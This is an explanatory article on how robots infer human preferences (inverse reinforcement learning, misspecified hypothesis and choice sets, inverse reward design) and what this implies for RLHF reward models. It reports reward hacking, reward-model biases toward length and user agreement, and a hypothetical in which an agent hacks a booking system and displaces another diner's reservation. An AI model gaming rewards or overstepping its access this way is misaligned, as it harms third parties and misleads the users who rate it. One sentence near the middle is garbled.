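# What Robot Preference-Inference Results Imply for Aligning Advanced AI

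## How robots infer what people want, and why it bears on AI alignment

Reward inference is the task of working out what a person wants from what they do, say, correct or choose. The result is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions, and a machine using it acts to maximize its total score. Since about 2015, roboticists have built robot arms, cars and simulated household robots that learn reward functions this way. Some of these roboticists have offered their results as lessons for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want, including systems without bodies, such as chatbots.

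The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. A complete run of states and actions, such as one walk from a gate to a front door, is called a trajectory, and its score is the sum of its rewards. The agent adjusts its behaviour to increase that sum. This process assumes that the reward function, the rule that determines each reward, has already been specified. For a long time, an engineer simply wrote it.

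### Why writing the reward by hand fails

Go is easy to score because its rules define a win. Driving is harder to score, and *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses it as an example of a task in which the designer can name the considerations but not know how to trade them off in a formula. Anca Dragan gives more cases in her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, which draws on six years of working one day a week at the self-driving car company Waymo. Engineers have to define passenger comfort and driving that does not frighten people. They also have to decide when a car may cross a double line, which is illegal in California but sometimes the right thing to do.

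According to the encyclopedia entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the usual workaround is to adjust the reward function until the highest-scoring behaviour is the one the engineers intended. This can take a great deal of effort, and it gives no assurance about untested situations.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes how adjusting a reward can itself cause problems. A reward that arrives only on final success is often too rare for an agent to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards for signs of progress. Those signs usually accompany success but have no value of their own, and an agent may find a way to collect the smaller rewards without succeeding. Researchers call this reward hacking. The survey's examples include agents that pursue intermediate rewards and never reach the goal, and agents that quit a game early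 to avoid losing points. To illustrate such failures for a lay audience, Dragan has used the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which floods the room because the spell did not include an instruction to stop (Brown, *AI agents that do what we want*).

Flaws in an objective are hard to see when the optimiser is weak. The talk *Optimized Misalignment* (Dragan, 2023) describes early robots that failed to pick things up and knocked into obstacles, so their designers had no reason to worry about the objective. Dragan's view changed when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the champion Lee Sedol. If machines were getting better at maximising whatever score they had, a gap between that score and what their designers wanted would do more harm each year.

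### Behaviour as evidence

The alternative treats the reward function as something in the person's head that the machine must maximise but never observes directly. In a description of a Berkeley lecture by Dragan, the objective is "a hidden part of the state", about which researchers get evidence from how people act and react, how they compare options and what they say. Under this approach, even a reward function that an engineer writes down is evidence about what the engineer wants.

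Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) was an early formal treatment of the problem. It studied how to extract the reward function behind optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell favoured learning the reward function over copying the behaviour because the reward function is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). For example, if a road closes, a machine that knows why a traveller took it can plan another route, which a machine that only copied the original route can't do.

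Two difficulties follow at once. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour (a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal), and people do not behave optimally in any case. Most later work therefore gives the learner a human model, an assumption about how a person with given wants would act, and lets it be a matter of probability. The usual choice is the noisy-rational model, also called the Boltzmann model. Write θ for what the person wants, a for an action open to them, and R(a; θ) for the score of that action given those wants. Then

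P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β · R(a; θ))

Dividing this by the sum of the same expression over all the actions the person could have taken gives a probability. Each extra point of reward multiplies the odds of an action by e^β, which is about 2.7 when β is 1. β sets how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers one justification for the noisy-rational formula. If the learner assumes only that a person gets, on average, within some margin of the best available reward, the formula gives the distribution that adds the least to that assumption. A wider margin means a lower β. Psychologists and economists also use the formula to model human choice. It is still an idealisation, and Dragan called it "completely wrong" as a description of people, though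 useful, in *Optimized Misalignment*.

With a human model in hand, the learner can reason backwards from action to wants by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) · P(θ)

Here P(θ) is the prior, the learner's belief about what the person wants before it observes the action a, and P(θ | a) is its belief afterwards. The learner scales its belief in each possible set of wants in proportion to the probability that a person with those wants would take a.

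### The path and the lawn

Suppose a person walks to their front door along a path, although cutting across the lawn would be quicker. A robot is watching, and it considers two possibilities: the person cares only about time, or they also mind damaging the grass. The path has a reward of −5 either way. The lawn scores −3 for someone who cares only about time and −7 for someone who also minds the grass. With β = 1 the noisy-rational model gives these chances of seeing what the robot saw:

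| What the person cares about | Reward of path | Reward of lawn | Chance of taking the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | −5 | −3 | 12% |
| Time and the grass | −5 | −7 | 88% |

The first figure, about 0.12, is exp(−5) / (exp(−5) + exp(−3)). The second, about 0.88, has exp(−7) in place of exp(−3). If the robot initially considered both possibilities equally likely, Bayes' rule gives 0.88 × 0.5 / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5), so it becomes about 88% sure that the person minds the grass. The person said nothing about grass and may not have known that anyone was watching.

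The robot's answer depends on every assumption behind it. If the person takes the path a second time, choosing afresh, the robot's confidence that they mind the grass rises to 98%. If the robot had assumed that the person was a very careless chooser, with β = 0.1, one walk would have raised its confidence only to 55%. If it had started out believing that only one person in ten minds the grass, it would have ended at 45%, still favouring haste as the full explanation. If a fence had closed off the lawn, the path would have been the only option, both kinds of person would have been certain to take it, and the robot should have learned nothing. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can go wrong in this way when it has to guess what the alternatives were. And if the person kept to the path because the lawn was wet, the robot would still divide its belief between its two original explanations,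 because Bayes' rule cannot add a third to the hypothesis space, the set of reward functions the learner can consider.

The same calculation applies to much more than walking. Jeon and colleagues reduce about ten kinds of feedback to one recipe, which specifies the options the person was choosing among and the robot behaviour each option corresponds to. They illustrate this with a robot crossing a small grid that has a rug in it. The person's preferences are represented by three unknown weights, for staying off the rug, keeping it clean and reaching the goal. They assume the person never makes mistakes, in order to see what each kind of feedback can teach.

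If a person compares two routes that both end at the goal and picks the one that avoids the rug, the robot can rule out every reward function that rewards walking on the rug. It learns nothing about the goal, because both routes reach it. A demonstration is a choice from all the routes the person could have shown, some of which miss the goal, so it also rules out reward functions that penalize reaching the goal. Pushing the robot's arm is a choice among possible pushes, and pressing the off switch is a choice of a robot that stops there over one that carries on as planned.

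### From robot arms to language models

Nothing in this mathematics mentions a robot. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the 2016 paper that introduced the assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows at the start, already *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*

 in its authors' own terminology, put that game forward as a definition of value alignment for autonomous systems in general. The closer link, though, runs through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant.

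A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe this as a reinforcement learning problem that lacks a rule for scoring how helpful an answer is. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action adds its token to the text. RLHF makes up for the missing rule in three steps. First, people pick the better of two answers to the same request. Developers then train a reward model, a network that scores answers, to predict those picks. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model. Developers ask for comparisons because choosing between two answers is easier and cheaper than writing a good one.

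To fit the reward model they need an assumption about how a person's choice reflects the scores, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(2) − R(1)))

This is the noisy-rational model with two options and β = 1. If the first answer scores −5 and the second −7, the probability of choosing the first is 88%, by the same calculation as for the path and the lawn. For this reason, Sun and van der Schaar classify RLHF as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. They extend the label to direct preference optimisation, a variant that uses the same formula but trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

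The robot in the example ended with its belief split 88% to 12%, while standard RLHF keeps only the single reward function that best fits the data. Dragan considers this a loss, and names keeping the uncertainty as a lesson from the Berkeley years. A learner that keeps track of its uncertainty is less likely to treat an accidental pattern in the feedback as a preference, although this does not help if the feedback is consistently wrong in one direction.

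Learning from preferences has more than one origin, and it did not simply pass from robotics to language models. In *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan recalled that colleagues at Berkeley were learning rewards from A-or-B comparisons in 2015 and 2016, work that "later, became known as RLHF". Kaufmann and colleagues trace the method to two groups who independently proposed it in 2011, and note that later writers often cite a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and others as the seminal one. The robot and language-model work share a formula and some researchers, so their results are worth comparing, though they may not agree.

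Dragan is the most prominent of those people, having gone from robot arms to leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, the maker of the Gemini models. The abstract for *What to optimize for*, a July 2025 lecture at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, presents that career as one continuous question. Dragan writes that what to optimise always seemed deeper and harder than how to optimise it, and that the experience is now "coming in handy" in work on Gemini. In the abstract for *Lessons from aligning robots to human preferences*, a talk at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, Dragan argues that the reward models behind large pretrained models fail to capture what people value, partly because they pick up confounding variables that are easier to learn and partly because they misinterpret human feedback. Robotics researchers have met both problems, but the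 abstract proposes only to ask how their lessons "might transfer". Because an abstract only states a position, the evidence has to come from the cases.

### Where the two settings differ

Whether a robot result says anything about a language model turns largely on four differences.

In the classic robot experiments, a person chose the features, which are the measurable properties of an outcome that the reward can depend on. Abbeel and Ng assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, and the rug example has three. The reward model in RLHF instead uses representations that a language model learned in training. These have room for far more than a short list, which can leave out what matters, but the danger shifts towards rewarding the wrong features. In a hypothetical example from Dragan, raters like a few emojis, the reward model scores emojis highly, and the language model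 learns to put them in everything.

Another difference is that a robot arm typically learns one job from one person, while a reward model for a chatbot pools the judgements of many people about many kinds of request, and those people disagree. If half of them would take the path and half the lawn, a single Bradley–Terry fit gives the two routes equal scores, as if everyone were indifferent, even though each person may have a strong preference. Dragan adds that people's wants change over time and that AI systems may influence the change.

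Users can't see much of what an AI agent does, a condition called partial observability. In Dragan's example, a user asks an agent for a table at a full restaurant. The agent hacks the booking system, replaces somebody else's reservation with the user's, and gets a thumbs up from the user, who sees only that they have a table. The user's sincere feedback therefore rewards a method they would have rejected if they had known about it.

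The last difference may favour the newer systems. The robots started with almost no information about people beyond what their designers built in, so they had to infer everything else people wanted from feedback. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing and can often predict what people would object to. Dragan's worry has accordingly shifted from machines that lack common sense about what people want to machines that have it but whose training target leaves it out. Dragan considers asking the model what people want promising but not yet dependable. In one example, a model gave opposite answers to the same moral question depending on whether the prompt also asked for an explanation.

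Researchers hold roughly three views on what the robot results are worth. Some, including Dragan, think the lessons carry over because any system that learns from human feedback has to interpret it. Others take the results mainly as a sign that reward inference is harder than people had hoped, since it depends on models of human behaviour. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan) calls these models an open research topic, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) raises the concern that they may lead to unsound conclusions from real data. A third group thinks the setting no longer fits how developers build AI. They can cite *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, in which Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe their Google DeepMind safety team's move from conceptual alignment schemes to work on current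 models, including a study that identifies supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) as the driver of Gemini's safety properties.

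## A robot arm that cannot represent what the person cares about

A person pushes a seven-jointed robot arm as it carries a cup through a kitchen, because they want the cup kept close to the table. The robot can learn from a push, but its designers gave it no feature for distance to the table, so no reward function in its hypothesis space describes what the person wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) opens with this scene. It extends *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), and Dragan is an author of both.

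The 2018 version reverses the setup, giving the robot a feature for the table but none for distance from people. When the person pushes the arm away from her body, she also happens to lower the cup. The robot infers that she wants the cup nearer the table and carries it that way for the rest of the task. A robot with a gap in its hypothesis space can therefore learn something false, which is worse than learning nothing.

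### Why keeping track of uncertainty does not help

A robot that spreads its belief over many reward functions can still make this mistake. Bayes' rule cannot add hypotheses, and it shifts belief towards whichever one explains an action best, even if they all explain it badly.

In the path-and-lawn example, suppose a dog is lying beside the path, and the person, who is afraid of dogs, takes a long detour to the front door. The robot cannot represent the dog, so it scores the path at −5 and the detour at −9, whether or not the person minds the grass. With β fixed at 1, the noisy-rational model gives someone who cares only about time a 0.22% chance of taking the detour, and someone who also minds the grass a 1.59% chance. Both probabilities are so low that the robot should suspect it is missing an explanation. But Bayes' rule compares them only with each other, so the robot becomes about 88%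 sure that the person is protecting the grass (1.59 / (1.59 + 0.22)).

It reached the same figure when the person took the ordinary path. The path and the detour each have the same reward under both hypotheses, so the robot's only evidence is that the person stayed off the lawn, and the strangeness of the detour doesn't affect the result.

### Learning β together with the reward

Bobu and colleagues' remedy is to stop treating β as a constant. If the hypothesis space contains roughly the right reward function, people's actions should look fairly sensible under it. If it does not, their actions will look close to random under every hypothesis, and random choice is what a β of zero describes. The robot therefore keeps a joint belief b over pairs of θ, what the person wants, and β:

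b′(θ, β) ∝ P(a | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Bobu and colleagues call β, used in this way, the robot's situational confidence. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the predictions unchanged, so they fix the overall magnitude of the feature weights in θ to make values of β comparable.

The β that best fits the detour is zero. A person choosing at random among the path, the lawn and the detour takes the detour one time in three, and any higher β makes that less likely, because the detour is the worst option under both hypotheses. When β is zero, both hypotheses also predict the same choices, so the robot learns nothing from the detour about whether the person minds the grass. Bobu and colleagues' software for demonstrations used nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. A robot that starts with equal belief in all nine values, and in both hypotheses, is only 53% sure after seeing the detour that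 the person minds the grass, and it puts 86% of its belief on a β of 0.1 or less.

How the robot should respond to a low β depends on the job. When it shares a task with someone, it can stop and ask what they meant. When it already has a job to do and accepts occasional adjustments, it can ignore the push. It can also act on its updated belief, which an unexplained push barely changes.

Bobu and colleagues tested this by asking 12 volunteers to guide the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot could represent three features: movement efficiency, distance to the table and distance to the laptop. They could not do exact inference, so they limited the robot to 19 weightings of these features and compared each demonstration with 1,500 sample trajectories. When they asked the volunteers to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred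 the correct weighting with a high β from ten of the twelve demonstrations. When they asked the volunteers to keep the cup away from their bodies, a feature the robot could not represent, the robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weightings at the lowest values of β.

### Corrections in real time

A robot can analyse a demonstration after it ends, but it has to react to a push while the person is still pushing. Joint inference over θ and β is too slow for that, so the 2018 paper splits the problem into two quicker steps.

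The robot begins with β. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push and measures the features of the result, such as how much closer the cup would come to the table. Then it works out the gentlest push that would have produced the same feature values. Someone who only wanted a lower cup should have pushed about that hard, straight down. If they pushed much harder, or mostly sideways, they were probably after something else. With u for the actual push and u* for the gentlest equivalent, the estimate in the 2020 paper is

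β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of a push (seven for this arm) and λ is the assumed cost of effort. As an illustration, set λ to 1 and let the push have a squared size of 10. If the gentlest equivalent has a squared size of 9, β̂ is 3.5. If a push of squared size 1 would have done the same job, β̂ falls to about 0.4.

The next step converts β̂ into p, the probability that the push was about something the robot can represent. To find out what values of β̂ to expect, Bobu and colleagues had another 12 people push the arm once per run. They asked for a change in the cup's height above the table, its distance from the person or its angle, so they knew the purpose of every push. They then recalculated β̂ with different features removed from the robot's list. It was significantly higher for pushes about a feature still on the list (p-value 0.0017) and close to zero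 for the others. Those other pushes still changed the listed features, so a robot that treated every push as being about a listed feature would have learned from them.

In slightly simplified form, the robot then updates its weights like this:

θ_new = θ_old − α · p · (Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path))

The weights are penalties, Φ lists the feature totals along a path, and α sets the size of each step. Earlier methods in effect always used p = 1. When p is near zero, the robot still yields physically to the push but barely changes its weights.

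### What the user study found

The main test compared this method with the older one on four tasks. In two, the arm carried a cup too high above the table, and in the other two it had gripped the cup at the wrong angle. For each fault, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. None of the twelve participants had used the robot before, though ten had a technical background. Each person used both methods, in random order and without knowing how they worked. Before each task, the experimenters showed them the faulty movement and the one they should teach.

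One measure was regret, the gap between the features of the robot's actual movement and those of the movement it should have made. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, estimating β significantly lowered regret (p = 0.001). It also shortened the path the robot's weights took as they changed (p = 0.0025), a sign that the robot was no longer switching abruptly between wrong inferences. When the robot had the feature, neither measure differed significantly between the methods. With twelve participants, that is only weak evidence that estimating β does no harm in this case.

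In a survey, participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), for example fewer corrections they had to undo. They did not rate it significantly better at doing the task as they wanted or at understanding what they wanted. These ratings fit the method's design, which keeps a push the robot can't explain from damaging the rest of its behaviour but doesn't teach the robot that the person wants the cup upright. The result depended on calibration with pushes whose purpose the experimenters already knew, a step Bobu and colleagues could not yet automate.

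### When a wrong explanation fits

If the dog is in the middle of the lawn instead, the person takes the ordinary path for the same reason as before, and the robot's explanation about the grass fits that choice well.

| What the robot sees | Belief that the person minds the grass, with β fixed at 1 | The same belief, with β learned | Where most belief about β ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long detour | 88% | 53% | 0.1 or less |
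| Ordinary path | 88% | 82% | 1 or more |

The person was avoiding a dog on both walks. Learning β helps the robot when the person's path looks odd, but hardly at all when it looks normal, and in that case the robot is confident and wrong.

The same thing happened with the real arm in a further test described in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification*. Volunteers again tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, but from a different starting position. Some of their routes also happened to stay clear of the laptop, and the robot concluded from one of these, with high β, that the person wanted to protect the laptop. Other volunteers passed close to the laptop, and their demonstrations gave a low β. When all twelve demonstrations were pooled, the robot's confidence was low, although the laptop explanation still ranked slightly above the others.

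Bobu and colleagues' proposed remedy is more varied evidence. If the robot watches for a month, the dog will sometimes be on the lawn, sometimes by the path and sometimes indoors. The person will cross the grass on some days and take the detour on others, and neither of the robot's explanations will account for all of these choices. But the more explanations the robot has available, the more evidence it needs. In *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, a short summary of the work, Bobu (2020) calls this the method's "greatest drawback" and a fundamental problem with more expressive models, in which some hypothesis might always fit.

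A low β is ambiguous too. When the volunteers had to keep the cup close to the table, the best motion under the robot's formula was to lower it to table height at once and hold it there. Most people lowered it gradually, which feels more natural. As a result, the robot had difficulty interpreting single demonstrations even though it had the right feature, but all twelve together indicated the right answer. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a faulty model of the human, which a separate section below covers.

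### Being wrong about the options

A robot can also have every feature it needs and still misjudge which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shop with two packs of peanuts. The shopper notices only the expensive one, which has flashy packaging, and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

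In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of the truth. Suppose the person does mind walking on the grass, but roadworks have closed the path. The real choice is between the lawn, at −7, and the detour, at −9, so they reluctantly cross the lawn. A robot that knew this would learn very little, ending with a 47% probability that the person minds the grass. A robot that believes the choice was between the lawn and the path sees the person take the option that someone who minds the grass would like least, and becomes 88% sure that they care only about time. Learning β does not reveal the mistake, because haste explains the walk so well.

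Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulation. A simulated person demonstrated a route across a grid with patches of lava, choosing the best from a limited set, and a simulated robot inferred the reward while assuming a different set. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that knew the true options. Its median was zero for every kind of error, since the mistake often left the robot's final route unchanged. The averages were less reassuring:

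| Was the best option really open to the person? | How the robot's assumed options compared with the real ones | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Some missing | 0.04 |
| Yes | Extra ones added | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, others added | −0.001 |
| No | Extra ones added | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, others added | 2.059 |

The roadworks example belongs in the bottom row, where the worst case had a regret of 24.7. The matching figures of 0.04 and −0.04 reflect a theorem in the paper. If the person would give the same feedback from either set, swapping the real set with the assumed one turns a harmful error into an equally helpful one, so the errors cancel when both arrangements are equally likely.

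Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options. This is a sensible way to avoid the bottom row, but it risks the peanut mistake, which comes from assuming an option that the shopper never considered. They drew most of their option sets at random, which they admit is unrealistic. In a separate test with a more lifelike bias, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the regret was 0.666.

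RLHF avoids the simplest version of this problem because the developer knows which two answers the rater compared. The problem remains with written demonstrations, because someone who writes an example answer for a chatbot to imitate may never have thought of a better one, and the developer cannot tell this from the training data.

### Reward models that can represent almost anything

Reward models are an extreme case of the drawback Bobu described because no short list of features limits them. In terms of the example, a reward model can represent the dog in many ways but may still rely on the grass.

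Reward models also have something like β. The Bradley–Terry formula fixes β at 1 but doesn't limit the size of the scores, so a wide gap between two scores has the same effect as a high β. A network that can't find a pattern in people's choices should learn narrow gaps, but one that finds a misleading pattern that predicts those choices will learn wide gaps, just as the robot became confident about the laptop.

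In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) looked for such patterns in five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench2 benchmark. To test for length bias, they wrote a short correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length and a padded correct answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems. An older model did no better than chance at choosing between the short correct answer and the wrong one, but it reliably preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one, so it was apparently rewarding length. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove this preference, instead penalised correct answers for being long.

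All five models shared other faults. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer cut their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When Fein and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt for questions that each model could judge correctly, the models sided with the user between 24% and 63% of the time.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. For vague or jargon-filled answers, their choices differed from people's in more than half of cases. The emojis in Dragan's example were hypothetical, but *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats a similar feature, exclamation marks, as one of five style biases to correct. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found higher scores for words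 with positive sentiment. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because a cheerful word is a reasonable reply to a prompt to name the greatest thing ever.

When a reward model's predictions differ from what people say they value, it is not always clear that the model is wrong. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compared what people said they valued in AI answers with the answers they rated highly. Length was the feature most strongly associated with their ratings, but the survey had never asked about it. The survey's own hypothesis space was missing something that mattered. A reward model trained on such ratings would correctly predict that people favour longer answers. The ratings alone can't show whether people want length for its own sake or because longer answers tend to contain something else they want.

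### Looking for other warning signs

If a good fit can hide a wrong explanation, developers need another test. They could train several models and check where they disagree. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate parts of a data set, using a language model's judgments in place of human ones. The models' average prediction was right on 92.0% of the tenth of new comparisons where they agreed most, and on 59.4% of the tenth where they disagreed most. Disagreement was a moderately useful sign of error. When a comparison the group got wrong was paired with one it got right, disagreement was higher on the wrong one 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

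The group was still wrong on 8% of the comparisons where its members agreed most. In those cases the models are like five robots that have all watched the person keep to the path. Formenti and colleagues note that the members of a group may share a wrong preference. They also trained language models to write pairs of answers that the group would disagree on. This raised the share of pairs that were both highly disputed and confirmed as errors from 4.4% to 9.6%. These pairs resemble the varied evidence that Bobu and colleagues wanted, except that language models produce them.

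Other methods search for the misleading features. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that looks for surface features that predict which answer was chosen, without being given a list of candidates. On RewardBench2, it found length, formatting and apologetic refusals. That test examined only the benchmark's data, so it shows which shortcuts a reward model could learn but not whether any model learned them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from a reward model's scores. It identified six likely faults from 50 pairs of answers, including higher scores for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Further training against these faults improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy.

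Finding a fault is easier than showing that a repair has worked. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in a network's internal activity that corresponded to length. This reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07 in the older model, and the five models lost little accuracy on RewardBench2. The same technique did not work for agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with right ones.

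Even a fix that appears to work can shift the problem elsewhere. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model with an added penalty for length. The model's answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither side effect occurred without the penalty. Misleading features tend to be correlated with one another, so when developers suppress one, training can push the model towards another.

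Standard tests miss this because they score a fixed collection of answers, while training moves the language model towards answers that the collection may not contain. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed collection can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects, even if the tester knows the true reward. They surveyed 30 published repair methods and found none with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They also prove that testers can do so if they examine the answers the model gives after training and track other features alongside the one they tried to fix.

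Bobu and colleagues wanted the robot to check whether any of its hypotheses explained the person's behavior, and the same check is therefore worth making for a reward model. Their method transfers less well. A low β was informative on the arm because three features gave the robot few ways to explain a push, and even there it failed when the cup happened to stay clear of the laptop. A reward model has far more ways to explain a rater's choices, so confidence in its scores is poor evidence that it has found the right explanation. Developers have to test it on answers for which the competing explanations predict different ratings, including answers that the language model learns to produce to get a high score.

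## The cleaning robot and the house of cards

Someone tells a robot to clean up a room that has an elaborate house of cards in it. How would the robot know not to clear away the cards? Dragan used this example in an October 2024 talk to describe a worry from about nine years earlier. The person who pushed the robot arm gave it some feedback, but here nobody has said anything about the cards, and the robot has to avoid the mistake before anyone can correct it.

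Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley tried to infer the missing preference both from the instruction, interpreted in light of the situation its author had in mind, and from the room.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to travel to a target. Alice expects dirt paths and lawns, so she writes a reward function that favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then encounters lava. Her reward function has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally drives straight through.

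Their remedy is to treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and to take account of where she expected the robot to work. She chose that reward because it led to good behaviour in the training environment. That environment had no lava, so a reward function with a huge penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour, and the robot can't infer from Alice's choice which of the two she would have wanted.

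The inference applies the noisy-rational model to the act of writing a reward. Let w be the true weights on the features, w̃ the weights Alice wrote, and φ̃ the average feature totals of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training. Alice is more likely to write weights that lead to behaviour she truly values:

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β · w·φ̃)

Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

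where Z(w) sums the exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written. Whatever she wrote, the robot would have crossed no lava in training, so the lava entry in φ̃ is always zero and the true lava weight has no effect on the result. The robot's belief about lava stays exactly where it started. Computing Z(w) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for every possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it.

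Uncertainty about lava is not enough to keep the robot out of it. Suppose the robot loses one point per step and assigns equal probability to a square of lava adding −10, 0 or +10 points. The direct route takes four steps, one of them on lava, and a detour takes eight.

| Route | If lava is −10 | If lava is 0 | If lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −14 | −4 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
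| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the direct route, as it would if it were certain lava didn't matter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore made the robot plan for the worst case among reward functions sampled from its belief, which favours the detour.

The experiments used grid maps. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate feature for each terrain, it reliably avoided the lava. It also coped with a form of reward hacking. Two sensors had always agreed in training, but in the tests one registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

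In a harder version, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 raw measurements per square. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward used those measurements directly. It did worse when her reward depended on a classifier that recognised only dirt, grass and targets. The robot then had to reason from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels. Those labels are not a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements, so it was harder for the robot to work out what her reward left uncertain.

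The method's caution can also make the robot miss good outcomes. The +10 in the table could be a pot of gold, and the robot would walk around that too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that robots would need to ask follow-up questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) had the designer choose between reward functions that the system selected to be informative. This substantially outperformed the original method in test environments.

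### Reading preferences from the state of a room

A person who came across the house of cards would probably be careful at once, even if they had never seen one before. In *Learning what to do by simulating the past*, Lindner and Shah (2021) attribute this to the visible effort. Someone must have stacked the cards, and they would not have taken the trouble unless they cared about the result.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. In the example of the path and the lawn, suppose the robot arrives after the person has gone indoors and sees only that the lawn has no footprints. It assumes that the person has walked to the front door three times. Someone who cares only about time leaves the lawn unmarked on 12% of trips, and someone who also minds the grass does so on 88%. The chance of an unmarked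 lawn after three trips is therefore about 0.17% for the first kind of person and 68% for the second. If the robot initially considered both kinds equally likely, it becomes 99.8% sure that this person minds the grass.

Usually the robot doesn't know what the person did, so the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the possible histories. With s₀ for the state the robot finds and T for the number of steps the person has taken,

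P(s₀ | θ) = sum of P(trajectory | θ) over all T-step trajectories that end in s₀

The algorithm, which Shah and colleagues call Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, searches for the θ that makes this sum largest, allowing for a prior. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) explains that the algorithm in effect looks for outcomes that take effort. A vase in a busy room stays intact only if people take care, so an intact vase is evidence that they value it. Dust gathers under almost any reward function, so a dusty vase is no evidence that anyone likes dust.

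Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with three alternatives in small grid worlds. The first robot followed its stated reward literally. The second also lost reward for any change to the room's features, and the third for making states harder to reach.

| What the robot should do | Stated reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for unreachable states | Simulating the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
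| Walk around a vase on its route | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pick apples, with no stated task | No | No | No | Yes |
| Keep the train powered, though the stated reward omits it | No | No | No | Yes |
| Walk around a vase far from the person's usual route | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The robot penalized for change broke the train to stop it from changing position. A robot that simulated the past did better because it could distinguish changes that people want from changes they don't. For example, it took two apples in a basket as evidence that someone had been picking them.

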